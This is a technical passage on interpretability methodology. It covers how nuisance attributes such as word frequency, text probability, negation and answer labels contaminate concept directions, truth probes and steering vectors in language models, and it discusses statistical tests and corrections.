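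*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes such a matrix for language concepts. It interprets near-zero entries as approximate separability and structured deviations as residual association between the concepts. The second interpretation requires checking the word lists first, because the effect of capital letters in a list of German nouns could be mistaken for an association inside the model.

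### Four explanations for a non-zero projection

If the control pairs project onto the gender direction more than random pairs do, there are several possible explanations. The target pairs may be unbalanced in frequency, the model's gender and frequency directions may really overlap, the control pairs may also differ somewhat in gender, or the inner product may be wrong. Different changes to the test can distinguish these explanations.

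| Explanation | Rebuild the direction from balanced target pairs | Use purer control pairs | Other separable concepts, same inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced target pairs | Projection falls to about zero | Projection stays | Orthogonal |
| Real overlap in the model | Projection stays | Projection stays | Orthogonal |
| Control pairs carry the target | Projection stays | Projection falls to about zero | Orthogonal |
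| Wrong inner product | Projection stays | Projection stays | Many overlap too |

The first step in testing for unbalanced target pairs is to check corpus counts for the target list. If the female word is not rarer on average, frequency imbalance can't be the explanation. If it is rarer, replacing some pairs with ones in which the male word is rarer can correct the imbalance. In the running example, replacing (1, 0.7) and (1, 0.3) with (1, −0.7) and (1, −0.3) moves the mean from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0), and the control pair's projection becomes zero.

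The age direction that also changed a person's sex, described earlier, is a case of this kind. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* addressed the problem by prompting a language model for balanced pairs and using only the tokens relevant to the concept. Because it made both changes at once, a cleaner result would not show how much the balancing contributed.

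For directions built from prompts, the prompt text alone sometimes reveals an imbalance. In the data behind *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a classifier given only which words occurred in a prompt predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Length alone gave 0.595, so checking only length would have revealed a modest imbalance and missed a nearly complete one in the words used.

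A real overlap remains after balancing the pairs and changing the controls. If the true gender axis in the example were (0.894, 0.447), balanced pairs would reproduce it, and the controls would still project 0.447 per unit of frequency. The projection would then not be contamination, and subtracting the frequency component would remove part of gender. Separable concepts cannot overlap under a causal inner product, so a projection that remains after other explanations are ruled out means either that the two attributes aren't fully separable in the model's vocabulary or that the inner product isn't causal for them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns about hidden imbalances, which are a reason not to conclude too early that the overlap is real.

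If the control differences include some gender, the male and female lists should give different projections. In the earlier example of drift, the male pairs have the difference (−0.2, 1) and the female pairs (0.2, 1). Along the estimated direction they project 0.268 and 0.626, which average to the correct 0.447. On a clean direction they would project −0.2 and 0.2. Comparing the lists fails to detect the drift if the rarer word is the more feminine one in both, and then only outside ratings of the words will help.

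A wrong inner product should affect many concepts at once. In LLaMA-2, for example, frequent⇒infrequent overlaps under the ordinary dot product with many concepts that should be separable from it, and these overlaps are much smaller under the causal inner product. A projection test for frequency that used the ordinary dot product could therefore have flagged clean directions. In Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues found that the ordinary dot product fails to reflect meaning at all. They suggest this is because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens as for predicting them.

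Concept directions can also be checked without an inner product. The product $\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma_W$ of a context vector and a concept direction stays the same under the transformations that change angles between unembedding vectors. If the gender direction gives different values for contexts that differ only in the nuisance, the choice of inner product can't be the reason. Park and colleagues ran a similar test with 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction separated the two groups, and the male⇒female direction had no predictive power. This suggests that the gender direction contains little of the difference between French and Spanish. A positive result for gender would have been hard to interpret, because the contexts differ in much besides language.

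### Sood's diagnostics for rejecting a concept subspace

Researchers who only need to know whether a direction is usable, not what is wrong with it, need a rule for rejecting it. Sood proposes one for pairs of texts, as part of a method for estimating the effects of a single concept, but reports no experiments with it. The method looks for a subspace of a few directions that captures most of the variation in the pair differences. It then scores the subspace on four properties, only one of which would reveal the contamination in the running example.

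The low-rank score is the share of the variation in the differences that the chosen directions explain. In the running example, a single direction explains 94% of the variation, even though it lies about 28 degrees from the true gender axis.

The stability score compares subspaces estimated from random halves of the pairs, or from different templates and domains. Four pairs are too few to split sensibly, but with a longer list of the same kind, the subspaces from both halves would have nearly the same tilt. Comparing domains might reveal the tilt if the frequency gap differs between them.

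For the alignment score, Sood checks whether the projections have the right sign and whether they track ratings of the concept. All four pairs in the example project positively, so a classifier using the projection would identify the female word in each pair.

The entanglement score combines two measurements. The first is the nuisance leakage described in the previous section, which is the correlation between each pair's nuisance gap and its projection. The second, cross-concept interference, requires pairs for a second concept. It involves estimating a subspace for each concept, measuring the angles between the two subspaces, and checking how well the coordinates for one concept predict labels for the other. If the second concept is frequency, this is close to a projection test. In the example, the angle between the gender and frequency directions is 63 degrees instead of 90. But like the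 heatmap, the angle has no sign and doesn't show which list causes the overlap. It also depends on the inner product; Sood uses the ordinary one, and there is no established alternative for a model's middle layers.

The scores lead to one of three verdicts. A "clean" subspace has high scores on the first three properties and low entanglement. A "noisy" subspace has moderate scores, and the researcher may continue the analysis if the results are labeled exploratory. The verdict is "no subspace" if the low-rank or stability score is low or the alignment score is very low, and the researcher should then not claim to have isolated the concept. Sood sets no numerical thresholds.

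The grounds for the third verdict don't include entanglement. A longer list like the one in the running example would give a direction with high scores for rank, stability and alignment, but also high entanglement. This direction would fit none of the three categories, and the nearest would be "noisy". That seems too lenient, because the direction isn't noisy and an analysis that used it would attribute effects of frequency to gender. When control pairs project clearly onto a direction and balanced target pairs remove the projection, it is better to reject the original direction and keep the rebuilt one.

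## Experiments that change only the nuisance

The projection test searches a finished model for words that already differ in the right way. Several research groups have instead changed a nuisance attribute and measured the change in a direction, or in a score based on it. Such an experiment can show that the nuisance caused the change if nothing else changed with it.

### Making "he" rarer

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) made one word rarer without changing how people use it. In the English Wikipedia of 2021, "he" occurs about 11.8 million times and "she" about 3.5 million times. They deleted sentences containing "he" at random until a million occurrences remained, and made two further versions with 100,000 and 10,000. "She" lost only a few percent of its occurrences. They then trained GloVe, FastText and skip-gram (a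 version of word2vec) word embeddings on each corpus.

They then gave every word $x$ a gender score,

$$\text{score}(x) = \cos(x, \text{she}) - \cos(x, \text{he}).$$

If all vectors have length one, the score is the dot product of $x$ with the difference between "she" and "he", so it is a projection onto a gender direction built from a single pair. The experiment shows how that direction moves when one of the two words becomes rarer.

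Valentini and colleagues scored 4,384 words from the Glasgow Norms, a list of English words that people rated from feminine to masculine. They left out any word whose own frequency changed much between the corpora. Because they deleted sentences at random, the remaining sentences are a fair sample of how Wikipedia uses "he". A word that made up 1% of the neighbours of "he" before the deletions should still make up about 1% afterwards. If the score measured only which words appear near "he" and "she", it would hardly change.

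The scores changed under all three methods. With FastText, making "he" rarer shifted words of every frequency towards female, until the list's average score was female. With skip-gram, only the most frequent words shifted. GloVe scores changed the most, with frequent words becoming more female and rare words more male. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler".

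The GloVe result is what one would expect if the direction contains frequency. In the original corpus, "he" is more common than "she". Reducing "he" to 10,000 occurrences makes it the rarer word, which reverses the sign of the frequency part of the direction, so frequent words then score as female.

The result doesn't depend on gender words. Valentini and colleagues found the same patterns with african/european and rich/poor, where they also duplicated sentences to make a word more common. Making "she" rarer instead of "he" had a similar effect in GloVe and skip-gram but a different one in FastText, which they can't explain.

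Deleting sentences changes more than the frequency of "he". The deleted sentences often contain "his" and "him" too, and other words lose some of their male contexts. "He" is common enough that up to 15% of all sentences could be affected, so part of the shift towards female may be a correct response to a corpus with fewer men in it. Wang and colleagues' doubling of the "boy" sentences has the same weakness on a smaller scale. But in GloVe, rare words became more male, which fewer male contexts wouldn't obviously cause.

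### Shuffling the corpus

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that avoids this objection by removing all context. The resampling experiment builds on this study. The experiment without context started with existing embeddings, GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text and word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Its gender score compared each word with eight female words, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter", and eight male ones.

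In GloVe, the roughly 3,000 most frequent words leaned strongly male, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male, and rarer words leaned slightly female. Gender scores again varied with frequency when the researchers trained both kinds of embeddings on Wikipedia.

Frequent words may really appear in more male contexts, so this alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with the scores. To find out, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia and retrained the embeddings. Shuffling keeps each word's count but gives "nurse" and "soldier" the same mix of neighbours, so neither has any real connection to one gender. A score that measured only associations between words would then be about zero for every word. If frequent words still lean male, the cause must be the word counts and how the embedding method handles them.

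The effect persisted after shuffling, so embeddings can show a gender association that the text does not contain. Averaged over five independent shuffles, words with more than about 10,000 occurrences had a strong male bias in both GloVe and skip-gram, and the bias grew with frequency. Rare words had a female bias in GloVe and a slight male bias in skip-gram.

As a comparison, they computed a score directly from counts, without embeddings. They counted how often a word occurs near the female words and near the male words, divided each count by how often that group occurs, and took the logarithm of the female-to-male ratio. In both the real and the shuffled corpus, this score leaned slightly male by about the same amount at every word frequency. Dividing by the counts of the gendered words thus removes most of the problem, though a count-based score misses similarities between words that never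 occur together.

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the embedding scores reflect the difference in frequency between the male and the female words. In their word counts, averaged on a logarithmic scale, the eight male words are about 3.1 times as frequent as the eight female ones. Most of this difference comes from one badly matched pair, because "hers" occurs only 5,706 times and "his" 9.6 million times. Without those two, the ratio falls to about 1.3. "Her" is twice as common as "him", and "girl" and "female" are more common than "boy" and "male", which offsets some of the gaps in the other direction. The resampling paper recommends choosing lists with similar average frequencies, but warns that this is hard to achieve for every word at once.

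Neither study involves a large language model. There is nevertheless a reason to expect frequency in unembedding vectors too. A language model trained on shuffled text could do no better than predict each word at its overall frequency, whatever the context. The formula for the odds between two words would then require

$$\lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{boy}) - \gamma(\text{lad})\big) = \log \frac{\text{count of "boy"}}{\text{count of "lad"}}$$

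for every context $x$. The formula has no separate constant for each word, so the model has to store the frequency ratio in the vectors. In real text the context does most of the work, but "boy" remains more probable than "lad" in most contexts, and the difference between the vectors has to account for that. How much of it lies along a given gender direction is a question for control pairs.

### The "likely" dataset

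The counterpart of word frequency for whole texts is the probability a model assigns to them. This matters for truth directions because true statements are often more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, estimated truth directions in LLaMA-2 models by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam."

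In one dataset of statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text. In another, about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlation is 0.95. A direction estimated from such data might represent only the text's probability.

"The Geometry of Truth" uses two controls to separate truth from text probability. The first is a dataset called "likely", made of 10,000 texts that each end with either the token LLaMA-13B ranks as most probable or the one it ranks 100th. These texts are neither true nor false, just as neither word in the control pair sofa/couch has a gender. The second is a set of negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for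 negated statements about Spanish words.

Probes trained on "likely" did poorly at telling true statements from false ones. They were accurate on the Spanish statements, where probability and truth are positively correlated, but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of text.

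That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that the truth direction is uncontaminated. In the running example, a direction built purely from frequency would be useless for predicting gender, yet the estimated gender direction would still be one-fifth frequency. To measure contamination, one would project the difference between the likely and unlikely texts onto the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark instead tested how well a direction built from the nuisance predicts the target.

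Their intervention experiment is less reassuring. They added a direction to the model's activations while it judged a false Spanish statement, and measured how far its answer moved towards "true". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement like a true one. They also subtracted the direction while the model judged true statements. The figures below are for directions computed as differences of means.

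| Direction built from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "likely" | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark call the "likely" direction a surprisingly good baseline, though still weaker than the truth directions. This holds in most comparisons, but in the 70B model, the "likely" direction turned false statements into true ones more effectively than three of the four truth directions did. They suggest that the high correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish statements may explain this, and list the result among their open questions. Running the same interventions on the negated Spanish statements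 would have been a better test of this explanation.

Adding the negations to the training data amounts to balancing the pair list. This change improved the city direction in all four columns of the table. For the number statements, it made the 13B direction much worse, even though probes trained on the combined data classified the Spanish statements more accurately.

### Later work on truth probes

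*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines these probes with a classifier that sees only a statement's wording and has no access to a model. It reports that the classifier, trained on the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, gets 49% of the Spanish statements right, which is chance level. The published 13B and 70B probes both reach 97%, so wording can't explain that transfer.

The results are worse for probes trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". The wording classifier scores 0%, presumably because a large number in first position makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. The 13B probe scores 7% and the 70B probe 55%. In the 13B model, a direction that looks like truth within one dataset mostly tracks the order of the numbers.

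Another nuisance is polarity, meaning whether a statement contains a "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separates a truth direction that keeps its sign when a statement is negated from one whose sign flips. At layer 7, the flipping direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and the stable one about 10%. Probes from early layers therefore mainly capture polarity, and a truth direction can be contaminated at one layer and much cleaner at a later one.

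Other researchers have extended the idea behind the "likely" dataset by reversing truth's usual correlations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes test sets in which true statements are less likely, contradict what the model's assigned persona believes, or coincide with disobeying an instruction. These reversals may explain why truth probes fail when a model plays a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) relies on truth probes but acknowledges that they might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

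Results on probe robustness are mixed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truthfulness representations degrade under superficial changes in how a statement is presented, across several models and probing methods. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B carry over to statements joined by "and", but less well to ones joined by "or". *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains grammaticality probes on plausible sentences and tests them on implausible ones. Accuracy drops only slightly, so plausibility, the suspected nuisance, contributes little in that case.

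Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, control the training data itself, as the resampling study does. In their one-layer model, a truth direction emerges when true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, because telling true statements from false ones helps the model predict what comes next. This shows one way a genuine truth direction can form, though only in a toy model.

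### Steering vectors and the answer label

Steering vectors add their own nuisance, the label the model answers with. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the second follows from the first and "contradiction" if the two conflict. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered "entailment" and got none of the 4,957 contradictions right in a test set of 16,384 items.

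The steering vector was the average activation in successes minus the average in failures, at layer 13 of 16. The paper is inconsistent about which items made up the two groups. For a contradiction item, success means writing "contradiction" and failure means writing "entailment", so the difference between success and failure is also the difference between two output words, and averaging can't separate the two. Accuracy on contradiction items rose to 100% when the vector was applied only to them, but a vector that simply made the model write "contradiction" would also reach 100%.

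Their transfer audit tells the two apart by using items on which the model needs no help:

1. Find kinds of items on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate. Here these were valid inferences, such as "Alice is a friend of Bob", therefore "Bob is a friend of Alice".
2. Add the steering vector on all of these items.
3. Measure the loss in accuracy and count how often the wrong answers are the label that the vector favours.
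4. If accuracy holds up, the vector may have repaired the reasoning. If it collapses towards one label, the vector is pushing that label.

On 500 such items, steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model answered "contradiction" on 298 of them, compared with 2 before steering. When the vector was extracted by principal component analysis instead of a difference of means, accuracy was 44.2%. In a similar test on MNLI, a standard dataset of natural sentences, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 35.4%.

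Further checks support the label explanation. Adding a constant to the label word's score, with no steering vector, gave the same accuracy as the vector on the benchmark and on three other reasoning tasks. The vector corrected all of the contradictions when Yuan and Vlachos applied it only at the label, and none when they applied it only while the model wrote its reasoning.

Even a vector computed from randomly assigned success and failure groups turned every answer into "contradiction". The paper attributes this to the confound. This probably happens because the difference between two random groups, though small, still lies mostly along the direction in which activations vary most, which here corresponds to the label, and rescaling the vector to a fixed length makes that difference large. The shuffled baseline from the projection test could fail in the same way.

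Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixes contradictions without ruining the other items. Yet their table for the vector applied to all items lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the audit. If the table is labeled correctly, a lower strength would have worked, and the one used in the audit was too high. An appendix suggests that the 100% figures may cover only contradiction items, which would remove the conflict, but the paper doesn't settle this.

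They also name three corrections, without reporting results for any of them:

- **Balancing the groups.** Successes and failures would contain both labels in equal numbers, so the label difference cancels. This is difficult here, because a model that never gets a contradiction right supplies no successes to balance with.
- **Projecting out the label.** One would subtract the part of the vector that lies along the unembedding directions of the label words.
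- **Swapping the labels.** In half of the templates the two label words would trade places, so that the contrast reflects the logic instead of the word.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether such corrections work. Gao, Peng and colleagues used questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers lettered A, B and C. They extracted a steering vector for "expected" under this lettering, froze it, and then reassigned the letters. The vector should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected", but if it encodes the original letter instead, it will keep favouring C.

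Across four models, the vector mostly followed the letter rather than the intended meaning. Its effect, measured as a change in log-likelihood relative to random vectors, was 4.63 under the original lettering. After reassignment, the effect was between 3.00 and 4.13 on the old letters and between −0.97 and 2.18 on the intended meanings. But with Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vector followed the meaning under all five reassignments. With MNLI, it followed the letter overall but followed the meaning in one model, Qwen.

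Gao and colleagues then applied something close to the second correction. They used the model's gradients to find the few directions that most affect its choice between letters, and split the steering vector into a part along these directions and a remainder. The first part has 15.4% of the vector's squared length and retains 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder retains 1.0%. Removing the first part did not make the vector follow the meaning any better, so in this case the correction removes the nuisance but leaves little that steers towards the target.

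Even a small share of contamination can matter, because the model's output is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In the running example, frequency accounts for a fifth of the squared length of the gender direction. Here a component with an even smaller share accounted for nearly the whole measured effect.

Extracting the vector earlier in the prompt worked better. When Gao and colleagues took activations from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. The third correction is to extract the vector under all six letterings and average the results, so that each letter appears equally often on both sides of the contrast. Gao and colleagues do this for one of their controls.

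### How these designs compare with control pairs

| Design | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | How often "he" occurs | The word and how people use it |
| Shuffling | The neighbours of every word | The count of every word |
| "Likely" dataset | How probable the last token is | Truth, which doesn't apply |
| Transfer audit | The rule being tested and the correct answer | The vector, the two labels and the task |
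| Reassigned letters | Which letter stands for which answer | The vector, the question and the answer options |
| Control pair | The word, and with it the nuisance attribute | The target concept, the model and the direction |

Resampling isolates frequency better than the pair boy/lad does, because "lad" differs from "boy" in region and tone as well as frequency, while "he" resampled to 10,000 occurrences is still the same word. However, every change of frequency requires training new embeddings. Retraining also produces a new direction, so the experiment shows that frequency can tilt a gender direction but not how far an existing one is tilted. A control pair tests the existing direction that a researcher wants to use.

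Shuffling goes further than a control pair because it removes gender from the text altogether, so an embedding can learn only a word's frequency. It therefore can't show how strong the frequency part is relative to a real gender signal. The "likely" texts are the most similar to a control list.

The transfer audit measures damage to the output instead of a component of the direction, and it changes the correct answer along with the rule. It works because repairing the reasoning and pushing the label lead to opposite predictions on items where the correct answer has changed. It can also detect a label that nobody thought to measure, whereas control pairs only reveal a nuisance for which someone has made a list. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids this limitation by planting a known topic imbalance in the training data.

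Reassigning letters comes closest to changing only the nuisance, because the link between a letter and an answer is arbitrary and an experimenter can change it in the prompt. A word's frequency, by contrast, is learned during training, so in a trained model an experimenter can vary it only by choosing a different word.

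## How much contamination the projection test can miss

A gender direction can be contaminated even if control pairs average close to zero along it. This could happen because the list of control pairs is short, the direction is noisy, or the control pairs differ too much from the target pairs. Researchers can estimate most of these errors in advance. The numbers in the calculations below are invented, except those that come from a named paper or from the size of LLaMA-2.

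### Too few control pairs

Suppose a researcher calls a direction contaminated if the mean projection of the control pairs differs from zero in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The mean then has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true mean must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. With $n$ pairs, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a single projection, the smallest mean the test reliably detects is

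$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 32 pairs, the smallest detectable mean is 0.495σ, or about half a standard deviation. If control pairs vary as much as random pairs, σ is 1.41 on the whitened scale, which makes the smallest detectable mean 0.70.

Whether 0.70 is a lot of contamination depends on how far apart the words in each control pair are along the nuisance attribute. On the whitened scale, one unit is one standard deviation of the vocabulary. If the rarer word of each pair lies 5 units further along the frequency axis, a mean projection of 0.70 corresponds to a cosine of 0.14 between the gender direction and that axis. The table gives the same calculation for the lengths of Park and colleagues' gender, frequency and plural lists.

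| Control pairs | Smallest detectable mean, in σ | Smallest detectable mean projection | As a cosine, pairs 5 units apart | As a cosine, pairs 1 unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.24 | impossible (above 1) |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 63 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With 11 pairs only 1 unit apart, even a gender direction that consisted entirely of frequency would often pass. (The table uses a normal approximation, and the exact t-test is slightly less sensitive for the shortest list.)

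A confidence interval is more informative than a pass/fail result. If 32 pairs average 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.69. The direction passes, but its cosine with the frequency axis could be as high as 0.14.

Pairs are easy to overcount. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) ran what amounts to a projection test in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They estimated directions in the Gemma-2B model for categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They then added the plant⇒animal direction to a context vector and computed how the log-odds between mammal words and reptile words changed. Mammals and reptiles are both animals, so each mammal-reptile pair holds the target fixed, and the change in its log-odds equals its projection onto the direction.

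The mammal/reptile changes averaged −0.06, compared with 5.13 for plant/animal pairs. For the fluid⇒solid direction, pairs of a crystal word and a food word, both solids, averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 1.54. With 50 words in each category, the minimum, there would be 2,500 pairs. If these were independent, the standard error would be 0.03 and the mean would be 12 standard errors from zero. But the pairs reuse the same 100 words, so the standard error is about 0.22 and the mean is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Control lists that use a word more than once, such as king/kings and king/King, have the same problem on a smaller scale.

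These averages are probably also smaller than those a list of word pairs would give. The estimation method minimizes how much the words of a category differ along the direction, which reduces differences between crystals and foods.

### Noise in the estimated directions

Noise in a direction shrinks its cosine with every other direction. In the running example, the target pairs share the difference (1, 0.5), which has squared length 1.25, and the control pairs share (0, 2), which has squared length 4. Suppose each pair's difference also includes independent noise with an average squared length of 10. Averaging 11 target pairs reduces the noise to a squared length of 10/11, or 0.91, and averaging 32 control pairs reduces it to 10/32, or 0.31.

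The noise in the two lists is unrelated, so on average it adds nothing to the inner product of the two means, which stays at 0.5 × 2 = 1. It does add to their lengths:

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 + 0.91}\ \sqrt{4 + 0.31}} = \frac{1}{1.469 \times 2.077} = 0.33.$$

The true cosine is 0.447. Most of the loss comes from the short target list.

The correction is to estimate the two lengths without the noise. The inner product of two different target pairs, $\langle d_i, d_{i'}\rangle$, contains the noise of each pair only once, so the noise averages out. The mean of these products over all $i \neq i'$ estimates the squared length of the shared difference, here 1.25. The same calculation for control pairs gives 4, and

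$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\text{mean}\,\langle d_i, c_j\rangle}{\sqrt{\text{mean}_{i\neq i'}\langle d_i, d_{i'}\rangle}\ \sqrt{\text{mean}_{j\neq j'}\langle c_j, c_{j'}\rangle}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 4}} = 0.447.$$

Statisticians call this a correction for attenuation. It is unstable when the pairs on a list share little, because it then divides by a number close to zero, and it can return a cosine above 1. The averages must exclude pairs that share a word.

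A simpler remedy is to compare the control projections with the target projections, using the same leave-one-out directions for both. In the example, leave-one-out directions built from 10 target pairs have an average length of 1.5 before rescaling. A control pair's projection is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and a target pair's is 1.25/1.5 = 0.83. Their ratio is 0.8, the same as without noise, because noise shrinks the gender and frequency components of the direction by the same factor.

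Noise in a real model can be much larger. Two random words in LLaMA-2 differ by a squared length of about 8,192 under the causal inner product. This is an upper limit for gender pairs, whose words are presumably closer together. Suppose the gender pairs share a difference of 10 units along gender and 5 along frequency, the same proportions as before. The figure of 10 is plausible because target pairs moved between 5.1 and 14.4 units in the three examples that Park and colleagues give for Gemma. The mean of 11 such pairs has a length of about 29.5, while the shared difference alone has a length of only 11.2. The projection per unit of frequency therefore falls from 0.447 to 0.17, and the test may miss contamination that it would otherwise have detected easily.

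### The choice of inner product

So far the running example has used coordinates that are orthonormal under the causal inner product. Suppose instead that they are the model's ordinary coordinates, and that across the vocabulary frequency has a variance of 4 and gender a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. The mean difference (1, 0.5) has a Euclidean cosine of 0.447 with the frequency axis. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the mean into (1, 0.25) and the cosine into

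$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{1 + 0.0625}} = 0.243.$$

The frequency gap is still half a unit, but whitening measures it relative to the spread of frequency across all words. That spread has a standard deviation of 2, so the gap is comparatively small.

The choice of inner product affects the test's sensitivity as well as the reported number, so the same words can pass under one inner product and fail under the other. Under the Euclidean inner product, a control pair with the difference (0, 2) projects 0.894 onto the direction, and the projections of random pairs have a standard deviation of 1.79. A test with 32 pairs detects a shift of this size, half a standard deviation, 81% of the time. Under the causal inner product, the same pair projects 0.243 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so a test with 32 pairs detects the contamination only 16% of the time.

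Whitening also shrank the overlaps of LLaMA-2's frequency direction, but it can increase an overlap too. Park and colleagues found that English⇒French overlaps with two other language directions under the causal inner product but has a low Euclidean inner product with them. In the example, if frequency had a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, whitening would raise the cosine to 0.707.

Which result matters depends on how the direction will be used:

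- **Steering with the raw direction.** Adding $\bar\gamma_W$ itself to the context vector changes the log-odds of a word pair by the pair's Euclidean projection. In the example, this favours the rare word of a (0, 2) control pair as strongly as the female word of a (1, 0) pair. The Euclidean test is the relevant one.
- **Steering with the whitened direction.** Park and colleagues add $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ instead. The effect on the control pair is then a quarter of the effect on the gender pair, and the causal test is the right one.
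- **Scoring words with the whitened direction.** The causal test applies here too, since the causal cosine equals the correlation between the words' gender and frequency scores.
- **Reading gender from a context.** The error depends on how much contexts vary in the part of the direction that comes from frequency. Neither test measures this, so the researcher needs contexts that differ only in the nuisance.

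### Near-zero cosines as the default

Two unrelated directions usually have a cosine close to zero anyway. For LLaMA-2 the typical value is 0.016, because a vector's squared cosines with the 4,096 axes of the space add up to 1 and so average 1/4,096, whose square root is about 0.016. Golechha and colleagues object on this basis that nonsense categories look as orthogonal as real ones.

They also argue that whitening encourages orthogonality. If a model had no more words than dimensions, whitening could make all word vectors exactly orthogonal, and made-up hierarchies would then satisfy the orthogonality theorem. For example, take six words in six dimensions, and call three of them a category and one of those three a subcategory. The category's vector is the average of its three words, so its squared length and its inner product with the subcategory's word are both 1/3. The category is therefore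 exactly orthogonal to the difference between subcategory and category, whatever the words mean. The post uses the sum of the three words, which would give −2 instead of zero, but Park and colleagues' definition of a vector's length requires the average. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so in a real model this holds only approximately.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier and shorter version of the objection, claimed that joy and sadness are orthogonal. Its evidence was a plot of words for joy, such as "mirth" and "bliss", against a sadness direction. Kiho Park, the first author of the work on hierarchies, replied that the plot involved no estimated direction for joy. When he estimated one from the same words, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the chance level in 2,048 dimensions. The two directions are therefore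 neither orthogonal nor opposed, perhaps because both contain something common to all emotions. This matters for the projection test because a plot of individual words can hide an overlap that shows clearly between averages.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added these:

1. **A random parent.** Replacing the category "animal" with an unrelated one gives cosines far from zero between the category and the difference. This is weak evidence, because it would also happen with random vectors. If $c$ and $p$ are unrelated and equally long, $c - p$ contains $-p$ and has a cosine of about −0.71 with $p$.
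2. **Shuffled word vectors.** Giving each word another word's vector removes the meaning but keeps the subcategory's words inside the category. Orthogonality survives, so most of it could come from the overlap between the word lists.
3. **Shuffled vectors and split lists.** Estimating each category from its own random 70% of words breaks the overlap. Orthogonality then survives for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, whose cosines are around −0.2.

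The third comparison is a good answer to the objection that hierarchical orthogonality is trivial. But it covers only hierarchies, so it doesn't show that a near-zero cosine between gender and frequency means anything.

Jiang and colleagues explain near-zero cosines by training rather than by dimension. A model represents each concept among both its context vectors and its output vectors. These two representations need a large inner product, so both tend to be long. To match the training data, representations of different concepts often need a small inner product, and long vectors with a small inner product are nearly at right angles. On this account, a near-zero cosine can reflect real separation. But high dimension also predicts cosines near zero, so a single cosine can't distinguish the two explanations.

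A contaminated direction still has a non-zero cosine with the nuisance direction in 4,096 dimensions, but a direction that represents no concept can pass the test too. A direction averaged from 11 random word pairs would pass nearly every control list, and so would a good direction tested with control pairs that share no difference. A pass therefore counts only if both the concept list and the control list first pass the leave-one-out comparison with random pairs. Held-out words distinguish real concepts from nonsense better than orthogonality does. In their work on hierarchies, Park and colleagues estimated each category from 70% of its words and scored the rest on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 with the real vectors and close to 0 with shuffled ones. According to a comment under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language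 Models*, the plots on both sides took their axes from the same words they displayed, so those words would lie along the axes in any case.

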